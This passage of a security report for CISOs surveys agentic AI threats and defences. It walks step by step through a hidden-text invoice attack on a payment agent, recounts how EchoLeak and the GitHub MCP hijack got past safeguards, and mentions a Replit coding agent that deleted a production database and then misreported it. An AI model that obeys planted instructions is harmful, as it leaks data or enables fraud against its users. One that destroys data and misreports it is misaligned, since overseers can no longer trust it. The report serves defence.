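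| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Text planted in an assistant's long-term memory distorts its answers weeks later |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker registers a fake agent, and the company's agents send it their messages |
| 8. Cascading failures | One defence agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and others shut down parts of the network |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | An assistant with a poisoned memory reports that a supplier payment has passed its checks, and a finance worker approves the fraud |
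| 10. Rogue agents | A coding agent at the software company Replit deletes a production database and then gives misleading reports about it |

OWASP highlights hijacking, tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege. The list combines expert judgement with known incidents, so its order doesn't necessarily rank threats by frequency or cost. One attack can fall under several categories. In the first example, the attacker changes the assistant's goal, and the assistant then misuses a legitimate email tool to achieve it.

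### From harm to route to category

The next table matches the harms that worry security staff to the experts' categories, with the payment agent as the example. The matches are judgements, and some routes could fit more than one category.

| Harm | Possible route | Agencies' category | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract prices leak | Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent attach the contract to an email | Behaviour | Agent goal hijack |
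| Contract prices leak | A thief uses the agent's token for the contract store | Privilege | Identity and privilege abuse |
| The company breaks privacy rules | A compromised invoice scanner, connected without review, copies personal data | Design and configuration | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| An employee misuses the agent | Someone outside finance gets the agent to delete a payment record | Behaviour | Tool misuse and exploitation |
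| Money goes to the wrong account | A false note in the agent's memory gives a new bank account for Harlow | Behaviour | Memory and context poisoning |
| Suppliers go unpaid | Linked agents pass an unclear invoice back and forth until the system stalls | Structure | Cascading failures |
| Nobody can explain a payment | Each of several agents logs only its own step | Accountability | No direct equivalent |

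The two rows about contract prices show why a CISO needs both kinds of list. The harm is the same, and the CISO would report it to the board in the same way, but would address the first route by limiting what the agent may send and the second by better protecting its token.

### Where CISOs and experts differ

The sources agree most on access. The agencies treat privilege as a key concern, OWASP highlights it, and participants in the Cloud Security Alliance meetings repeatedly raised identity and least privilege. A CISO with time for only one improvement could reasonably tighten permissions, since that limits the damage from most of the routes in the table.

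Accountability is Betz's main concern, an unresolved question from the closed meetings and one of the agencies' five categories, but it is not among OWASP's ten. Sotiropoulos recommends detailed logging as a countermeasure, which makes sense in a list for people who build and defend agents. But for an executive who must explain a loss, being unable to reconstruct what happened is a problem in its own right.

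Breaches of data rules came second in Darktrace's survey, but neither expert list has a category for them. OWASP's list also has no category for agents the company doesn't know about, although participants in the closed meetings considered an inventory of agents a basic requirement. Lists of technical threats tend to leave out management failures like these.

The experts pay more attention than security staff to failures among several connected agents. OWASP devotes two categories mainly to these failures, and the agencies devote most of one category to them. Darktrace's eight concerns include nothing comparable. Security staff may have overlooked these failures, but a company whose only agent prepares invoices has little reason yet to worry about fake peer agents.

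The Cloud Security Alliance wrote in July 2026, seven months after OWASP published its list, that clear frameworks and control guidance for governing agents were largely absent. The alliance offers to write such guidance, so it has some interest in finding a gap. But the complaint is plausible, because a list of attacks doesn't cover how a CISO should classify an agent, when to retire it or whom to hold responsible.

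### Which threats have researchers tested?

Experts may list a threat because they consider it plausible, even if no one has tried it on a working agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares the threats listed with those tested on agents. It reviews 66 studies and sorts the threats into 32 families, then examines 22 studies in which researchers attacked agents and published at least some of their code, data or other materials.

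Those 22 studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules), poisoned memory and attacks through tools. One, AgentDojo, hides instructions in the data that tools return to an agent in simulated settings such as email and banking. It has 629 security test cases and checks both whether the attacker succeeds and whether the agent can still do its normal work. Another, MCPTox, tests malicious tool descriptions with 45 live MCP servers. These experiments cover much of OWASP's first, second, fourth and sixth categories. Several also demonstrate data theft, which is the first concern of security staff.

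There is less evidence on connected agents, since only six of the 22 studies test several agents and the rest test one. In one of those six, an attacker intercepts and changes messages between agents. But in the experiment that Baek and colleagues examine most closely, the attacker succeeds by changing answers to multiple-choice questions, which is far from causing a fraudulent payment.

Baek and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate three results that often all count as a successful attack. For the payment agent, the mildest would be the model repeating a false bank account in its text. It would be worse if the agent then chose to pay that account, and worse still if a false payment record appeared in the finance system. A CISO should ask which of the three a reported success rate measures.

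Attacks that persist from one session to the next, weaknesses in human oversight and failures of governance get less coverage. None of the 22 studies lists the theft of an agent's access token among its demonstrated attacks. That omission matters less than it seems, because criminals have long stolen tokens from ordinary software, and an attacker can use a stolen token without involving the model.

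The gaps apply only to the studies that Baek and colleagues selected, which excluded experiments with no public materials. Other researchers may have tested some of the missing threats. The selection probably also reflects what is easy to test. A researcher can run a poisoned invoice through an agent hundreds of times overnight, but needs human participants to test whether a tired clerk approves a false payment.

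Only seven of the 22 studies test a defence, so a CISO can learn more from this research about which attacks work than about how to stop them. None of the 22 lists deceiving a human approver among its demonstrated attacks, although OWASP's ninth example describes that fraud and the manufacturer relies on its clerk to catch it.

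## How can an attacker take over a company's agent through what it reads?

An attacker can take over an agent by planting instructions in an email, document, web page or tool description that the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection. Newer models generally resist it better than older ones, but none resists it completely, so the harm from a successful attack depends largely on what the agent can access and do.

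### How the attack works on the supplier-payment agent

Suppose a criminal wants to steal the manufacturer's next payment to Harlow Castings. The criminal has no login and no access to the agent, only the address of the accounts mailbox.

1. The criminal emails an invoice that looks like one of Harlow's. The attachment contains a passage, perhaps in white text on a white background, that gives a new bank account for Harlow and asks the reader not to mention the change.
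2. The agent opens the email. The software around the model copies the text of the email and attachment into the model's input, next to the finance department's instructions and the descriptions of the available tools.
3. The model chooses its next action from all of this text together. If the passage looks enough like a legitimate instruction, the model may follow it.
4. The model requests a payment to the new account, and the software creates it under the agent's own login. The payment system accepts the request because the login is valid.
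5. The agent reports that Harlow's invoice is ready. The clerk sees a routine payment for a plausible amount, awaiting release.

The attack can fail. Harlow's contract still lists the old account, so the model may detect the conflict, and a careful clerk may check the number. But the criminal loses very little from a failed attempt and can word the next invoice differently.

The weakness is in step 3. A large language model reads its input as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Developers mark which parts come from the company and which from outside, and train models to give the company's parts priority. But the marks are also tokens, and the model learned how to treat them from examples, so nothing guarantees that it will give the company's parts priority. Attackers have succeeded with text that imitates these marks or the model's own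 reasoning.

### Why there is no clean fix

Many programmers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website puts the text from a form directly into a database command, so a visitor can type a command instead of a name and the database will run it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is dangerous to treat the two attacks as similar. SQL injection has a clean fix because a database can handle commands and data differently. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and sends that text separately, so the database can't run it as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token.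 David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

He therefore advises designers to plan for the attack succeeding by assuming that anyone who can get text in front of the model can also use its tools. For the payment agent, that means asking what a criminal would do with direct access to the mailbox, the contract store and the payment system. If the company couldn't tolerate the damage even after adding safeguards, the job may not suit a language model.

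David C also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when most websites relied on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches before better habits spread. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software in much the same way. The comparison may be too hopeful, since website programmers had a reliable fix to adopt once they took the problem seriously.

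### What an attacker needs to steal data

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and named it after SQL injection, because both attacks mix trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads content that an attacker could have written;
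- it has a way to send information out.

The payment agent meets all three conditions. It reads confidential contracts, opens emails from strangers, and can write to suppliers. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft, but each serves a purpose. Without outgoing email, for instance, a clerk would have to ask suppliers for every missing order number.

The agent's ability to send data out is the easiest condition to overlook. Willison points out that an agent doesn't need an email tool to leak data. A web address can carry information, so the agent only has to load an image from an attacker's site or show the user a link to click.

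His three conditions cover only data theft. The criminal who redirects Harlow's payment doesn't need private data, just an agent that reads outside text and can create payments. A CISO who used the conditions as a complete checklist would miss that fraud.

### EchoLeak: a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a single email from outside the company could make it leak that material. They named the flaw EchoLeak and published it in June 2025, after Microsoft fixed it.

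*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the firm's own account. The attacker's email stayed in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put the most sensitive information it had found into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

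The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything, but it still depended on the employee using Copilot normally.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed the email because the instructions in it read like a request to a human colleague. Another safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed those written in a less common format. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, so the researchers sent the image request through an approved Microsoft service that passed it on.

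Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a CISO who checked its list of tools could easily have concluded that it had no way to send data out of the company.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. The attack worked against a widely used product, but there is no evidence that criminals ever used it.

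Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Aim Security's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that this was unusually long, partly because the problem was so new that it took time to involve the right teams. Ravia knows of no setting that would have protected customers while they waited. Aim Security sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress how exposed customers were.

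Researchers found a similar flaw that year in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search a user's Gmail account and the web. A hidden instruction in an email could make the feature send inbox data to an attacker's web address. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains, the request came from the AI provider's servers, so a company that monitors its own browsers and laptops might see nothing. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025.

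### The hijack through GitHub's MCP server

Developers use GitHub to store code in "repositories", which can be public or private. Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security firm Invariant Labs, describes how the firm used an issue to hijack an agent.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. They connected it to Claude Desktop, an app from the AI developer Anthropic, through GitHub's official MCP server. Then they planted instructions in an issue on the public repository and asked the agent to look at the open issues.

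The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The leak included the names of private projects, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching, so the confirmation step no longer protects them.

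GitHub could not have solved the problem with a patch, because its server had no bug and was carrying out valid requests from an authorised account. Microsoft could repair Copilot because it controlled the whole product. But when a company connects its own agent to GitHub, a mailbox and a contract store, no single supplier can fix the combination. Willison makes the same complaint about MCP in general, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources.

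Invariant Labs recommends its own scanner and guardrail software, but it also advises least-privilege access to repositories, which doesn't require a purchase. It suggests limiting each session to one repository, which would have stopped this leak but would also prevent the agent from doing legitimate work across two repositories.

### Poisoned tools and packages

In the GitHub case, untrustworthy text reached the agent through trustworthy tools, but an attacker can also tamper with a tool itself. A model decides when and how to use an MCP tool by reading its description, which the tool's supplier writes. That description joins the same stream of text as everything else the model reads, so a dishonest supplier, or anyone who has hacked an honest one, can put instructions in it. The MCPTox experiments mentioned earlier tested attacks of this kind.

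If the manufacturer adds a connector that reads scanned invoices, the connector's description could contain an instruction to include the full contract with every scan request, which would send Harlow's prices to whoever runs the connector. A poisoned description can influence every job for which the connector is available, while a poisoned invoice matters only when the agent reads it. The connector's supplier can also change the description after the company has approved it. Companies can prevent this by locking the connector to the version they reviewed, but they then have to review each update, including those that repair security flaws.

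Coding agents face the same problem with packages, the software components that developers download. An attacker can place instructions in a package's documentation, comments or configuration files, and an agent that reads them may obey. A package can also contain ordinary malicious code, which does its damage as soon as the agent runs it, without having to mislead the model. Better resistance to prompt injection does not stop this code, so the company needs older controls, such as a list of approved packages and an isolated environment that holds no valuable passwords or keys.

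### How often do attacks succeed?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in March and April of that year. More than 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks through outside content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

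*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The security firm Gray Swan, which had helped run the 2025 competition, then held one devoted to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to write, such as a product review or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Software checked the agent's actions,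 and an AI model judged the answer.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Agents that call tools, like the payment agent, were easier to attack (4.8%) than agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) or write code (2.5%).

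These rates can't be compared with the 27.1% from 2025 to show progress, because the earlier competition counted sessions and the later one counted individual attempts. They also overstate a real attacker's chances in one respect, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A criminal emailing the manufacturer would have to guess much of this.

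In another respect, the rates understate the danger. They average over all attempts, including beginners' attempts and early drafts, but a real attacker may need only one success. Participants eventually broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%, although only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. The share of scenarios is closer to what a CISO facing a persistent attacker needs to know.

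Changing models may not stop an attack either. Dziemian and colleagues retried the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the other models, and 44% to 81% of the attacks worked, depending on the model. One attack template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

### Do newer models resist better?

A developer's newer models usually do better than its older ones on the same test. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro. But they developed at most 369 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and without those, at least 36% of the rest would still have worked on it.

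Anthropic likewise reports that its Sonnet 5 model resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Its system cards, the published reports of a model's test results, give unusually detailed figures for the larger Opus models. The table draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's article on the Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

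| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
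| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is the clearest improvement, since both models were given the same test. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark that may have used different attacks, so they can't be compared directly with the others. The two kinds of test on Opus 4.6 show that results depend heavily on the task, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 0% for a model that fails most of the time in another setting.

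The zero attack success rate for Opus 5 is impressive but doesn't prove immunity. If the true rate were 2% and each scenario were one independent try, 129 scenarios would still produce no successful attacks about 7% of the time. The Decoder also describes the near-immunity as applying to Anthropic's own software, so a manufacturer that builds a payment agent on the same model can't assume the same result. Anthropic had reduced the rate to about 1% in an earlier version of its browser agent and still called that a "meaningful risk".

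Results for other developers are less encouraging. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a table of benchmark results from May, shows attack success rates of 10.7% against Opus 4.6, 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 rarely fails when an attacker types instructions directly, but fails more often when attacks come through tools and outside content, as they would against a payment agent.

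These differences seem to depend more on each developer's training methods than on a model's general ability. Dziemian and colleagues compared success rates for the 13 models they tested with the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found only a weak link, which could be due to chance. A CISO should therefore ask how a particular model performed on the kind of task the agent will do, with how many attempts, and with which safeguards switched on. Developers publish such different figures that the answers may not be comparable, so a company with an important agent may have to run its own test.

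### What the defences guarantee and what they cost

Filters check text for signs of an attack before the model acts on it. They are easy to add and can catch many attacks. Meta combines a filter for incoming text with a checker for the agent's behaviour. VentureBeat reports that together they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks described earlier.

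But a filter can't guarantee protection, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The EchoLeak email got past one. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. Nasr and colleagues found that a defence can look excellent against a fixed set of attacks and still fail against people who study it. A stricter filter also blocks more genuine mail, because genuine mail can contain instructions too, such as a real email from Harlow asking the manufacturer to use a new order form.

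Developers can train the model itself to ignore instructions from outside. This makes the agent only slightly less useful to the customer, and Dziemian and colleagues' finding about training methods suggests that it works to some extent, but it offers no guarantee. Their competition included SecAlign, a Meta model specially trained to resist prompt injection, which was among the models released for anyone to run, a group that was generally less resistant. A trained model also still has to follow reasonable requests from outside. If Harlow asks for a reply in German, the finance department would like the agent to write in German.

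Because filters and training only lower the odds, David C recommends putting most of the effort into fixed limits on what the agent can do. Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a simple version. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes input that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
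- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. The list resembles Willison's, but its last property includes changes as well as leaks, so it also covers the fraudulent payment.

The payment agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it would need supervision. The manufacturer's clerk already approves payments, but nobody approves the emails in which the agent asks suppliers for missing details. Someone would have to check those too, since they could contain contract prices, and this would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

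An agent with only two of the properties can't complete a theft that requires all three, but it can still do other damage. For example, an agent that reads outside text and can change records might delete them, even if it has no access to anything private. The rule also depends on correctly identifying which properties an agent has, and EchoLeak showed that an assistant with no email tool could still communicate with the outside.

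David C mentions a stricter idea from an online discussion between Willison and another developer. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's permissions. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would make the payment agent very safe but nearly useless, because it has to look up a confidential contract as soon as it has read the invoice.

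CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep more of the usefulness. It divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. One model sees only the finance department's request. It writes a short program: read the invoice, find the contract, compare the prices, create a payment to the account in the contract.
2. Another model reads the invoice and fills in the values the program needs, such as the amount. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
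3. The software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each action, it checks the company's rules, such as one that a payment may go only to an account taken from the contract store.

A hidden instruction in the invoice can't add a step, because the program was written before any model read the invoice. It can't change the bank account either, because the software would detect that the new number came from an email. Neither protection depends on a model recognising the attack.

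CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the values are true. A fake invoice can still state an inflated amount, and the payment will go ahead unless the comparison with the contract catches it. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. In the researchers' own tests on AgentDojo, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The loss could be larger in less predictable jobs. If Harlow writes to ask for payment in two instalments, the program has no step for that because it was written before the agent opened the email, so the request goes to the clerk.

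The manufacturer can use part of this idea without adopting the whole design. Its payment system could refuse any account number that isn't on a list of suppliers' accounts that only finance staff, not the agent, can edit. This would block payment to the criminal's account however the invoice was worded and whichever model read it. But a person would have to handle every genuine change of bank account.

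## Why are agents' identities and permissions hard to manage?

When companies manage access, they assume that each account belongs to one person, who has a job, a manager and a last working day. An agent has none of these unless someone assigns them, and it often runs on an employee's login or on a key that several programs share. A manufacturer can forbid its payment agent from releasing money, but the rule works only if the payment system can distinguish the agent from the clerk whose login it uses.

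### From the first day to the last

When a clerk joins the finance department, her personnel record prompts IT to open an account in her name. Her role determines her permissions, so she can release payments but can't edit salaries. Every few months her manager reviews those permissions and removes any she no longer needs. When she leaves, IT closes the account. Companies often get this wrong, such as by letting people who change jobs keep their old access, but every step has a trigger and someone responsible for it.

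A clerk can build an agent in an afternoon with software the company already uses, and IT won't learn of it from a personnel record, as it would with a new employee. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), such shadow agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on platforms for language models (47%), followed by online software with built-in automation and workflows written by developers (40% each). Companies have probably approved many of these products, so a list of approved software won't show which agents are running in it.

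The easiest way to give the new agent access is to let it use the clerk's login. The agent can then release payments, as she can, although its job is only to prepare them. People hold many permissions they rarely use, which does little harm while they have no reason to use them, but an agent that misunderstands its goal or obeys a planted instruction may use any permission it has. The payment system also records the agent's actions under the clerk's name, so investigators may be unable to tell them from her own.

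Several agents may share one key. If three agents use the same key to the contract store, it must carry enough permissions for all three, and IT can't block one agent without stopping the others. Sub-agents can spread access further. Suppose the payment agent starts a sub-agent for each attachment and gives it its own token for the payment system. The sub-agent, which reads text from strangers, could then create payments too. It may exist for only 20 seconds, so it would never appear on a manager's list.

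Periodic access reviews also work less well for agents. A manager knows whether a clerk still needs the salary files, but may not know what an agent's token for the contract store allows. The agent may also gain a new tool between reviews.

An agent has no leaving date to prompt anyone to close its accounts, so if the finance team stops using it, the accounts stay open until someone remembers them. When a clerk who runs agents leaves the company, closing her account stops any agent that uses her login, perhaps just before payments are due. An agent with its own key keeps running with nobody in charge of it.

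### How much of this is new?

Non-human identities were hard to manage long before agents. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST, says many of the current challenges have plagued identity management for decades. Security teams often leave a machine's key unchanged for months or years because changing it can stop a service that depends on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that 92% of organisations don't change machine credentials every 90 days, according to a survey of more than 500 security professionals by SANS, a training organisation. The 76% in the article's title is the share of organisations that reported growth in non-human identities, not the size of the increase.

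We can also learn little about agents from other large figures. Daily Tribune's *Machine identities swamp real users* (2026) reports 109 machine identities for every human one, but that count includes certificates and ordinary service accounts. The figure comes from a survey of 2,930 security decision-makers that Palo Alto Networks commissioned. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers* covers a survey of 750 people by the security vendor SpyCloud, in which non-human identities were the way in for 31% of intrusions, compared with 17% for social engineering. That 31% also combines agents with service accounts, keys and tokens.

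Agents do add one difficulty. A developer can list the records an ordinary program will need because the program follows fixed logic, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can write a complete list in advance. If the manufacturer grants too little access, the agent gets stuck on the first unusual invoice, but granting enough for every unusual invoice gives it permissions it doesn't need for most invoices. The questions in a February NIST concept paper include how to apply least privilege to such behaviour, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

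Business pressure encourages security teams to give agents too many permissions. A study for Delinea, which sells access controls, found that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI (Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises*). Delinea has a commercial interest in this finding, but the pressure is plausible because a finance team notices at once when its agent stops working, but may never notice that the agent has a permission it doesn't use.

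### How a trusted agent becomes a confused deputy

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, described earlier, an attacker uses a compromised minor tool to make an agent with broad permissions change contracts and approve payments. The fraud succeeds because each system checks only whether the agent has permission to take the action, not who asked it to act. Other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's output, so they may accept a fraudulent approval as genuine.

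The agencies recommend rechecking identity and permission at every request through a central "policy decision point", software that allows or refuses each action. How much of the attack this would have stopped depends on what the software checks. The table compares three versions of the check and adds an attempt that the attacker makes after the company has become suspicious.

| What the attacker tries | Permission checked once, at deployment | Agent's permission checked at each action | Agent, task and requester checked at each action |
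|---|---|---|---|
| Have the agent change a contract | Succeeds | Succeeds, because the agent may edit contracts | Fails, because no authorised employee asked for a change |
| Have the agent approve a payment | Succeeds | Succeeds, because the agent may approve payments | Fails, because the payment matches no approved order |
| Try again after the company withdraws the agent's payment rights | Succeeds while the old approval remains in use | Fails | Fails |

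Repeating the same simple check therefore stops only the last attempt. It would have helped more in the agencies' customer-support example, where the agent kept relying on an approval given at start-up that should no longer have applied. To stop the procurement fraud, the company also has to narrow the agent's permissions and check that each action matches a real task.

That check can't rely on the agent to say who made the request, because a misled agent may give the wrong name. The information has to come from a signed record that the model can't write. Even then, an attacker could wait for a genuine order and inflate the invoice by slightly less than the rules allow.

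### How many companies know their agents?

In an Okta survey of 306 CISOs and other senior security executives, finalised in June 2026, only 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment. Slightly fewer said they could centrally control what agents access (46%) or authorise what individual agents do (45%). Fewer than 30% strongly agreed.

In Okta's survey, a quarter of the CISOs said they treat agents exactly like human users, 21% said their organisations use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, and 20% said they leave access management to whichever team deployed the agent. A third of the respondents were in the UK and a quarter in Japan, so the global figures depend heavily on two countries. The American results that Okta highlights come from about 43 people.

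Okta, which sells identity software, argues that mature identity governance makes agents easier to stop. Half of the companies in its "advanced" group can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all respondents. But Okta's definition of "advanced" includes automated, real-time access controls, so much of that advantage follows from the definition.

The Cloud Security Alliance survey is better evidence of how far such confidence can be trusted. In January 2026, the alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they didn't know about, and 41% of respondents had done so more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility.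 If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were confident despite having discovered unknown agents within the year.

The alliance headlined its press release with the claim that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. This overstates the survey's finding, because an agent is no longer unknown once the security team finds it, and finding one may mean the search works. Still, the overlap is a good reason to treat Okta's 47% as a measure of confidence rather than knowledge.

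Companies are better at setting up agents than at retiring them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of companies clearly document an agent's purpose and 68% review permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents and only 19% are highly confident that they retire agents fully. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. Most therefore lack the automatic refusal that the procurement scenario calls for.

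### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many companies using it had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Such a connection uses an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another without the owner's password. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to take data from Salesforce customers on a large scale.

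The attack began months earlier. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, downloaded material from its repositories and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for more passwords and keys. The attacker also used tokens for another Drift integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the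 tokens on 20 August.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and studied how the support system worked. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of this only on 23 August, three days after the tokens stopped working. It searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare access tokens, and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious activity with any of them.

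AI mattered very little to how the attack worked. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline, but none of the accounts from Google, Salesloft or Cloudflare describes anyone manipulating a model. The attacker queried Salesforce directly with the stolen tokens, and tokens from a calendar app would have worked just as well. AI mainly gave companies a reason to connect the agent to Salesforce. The case is still relevant to agents because the manufacturer's agent also depends on a token for its contract store.

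After Salesloft's update of 6 September, CyberScoop noted that the company hadn't explained how the attacker got into GitHub or why Salesloft had stored the tokens in the cloud environment. In its final summary, Salesloft added that the attacker used GitHub access tokens to look for further secrets, but it didn't explain where the GitHub tokens came from.

### Giving each agent its own identity

The usual first remedy is an inventory that names a human owner for every agent. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026), a brief covering an event held by the identity vendor SailPoint, lists such owners among the next steps for companies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want companies to compare the inventory regularly with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent or key not listed. A shadow agent with its own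 unregistered key would then fail to log in, but one using the clerk's login would still get through because it would appear to be a registered employee.

**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. The agencies advise companies to replace permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is done. For example, the payment agent could get a token that gives it access to Harlow's contract for ten minutes while it checks one invoice.

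The Drift thefts show the limits of this remedy. A ten-minute token would have lasted long enough for the three-minute export from Cloudflare. The stolen material also included refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire, so shortening the life of access tokens alone wouldn't have kept the attacker out. Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its integrations every week. It also recommends limiting each integration to the access it needs and accepting connections only from approved internet addresses. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, so this last control could have blocked the logins that came from elsewhere, but it would not have blocked an attacker working inside Drift's own systems.

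**SPIFFE** is an open standard that gives a running program an identity it can prove cryptographically. When the payment agent starts, a trusted server checks facts such as which program it is and which machine it runs on, then issues it a short-lived, signed identity document. The contract store checks the signature before letting the agent in, so nobody has to put a permanent password in the agent's code, where a thief might find it.

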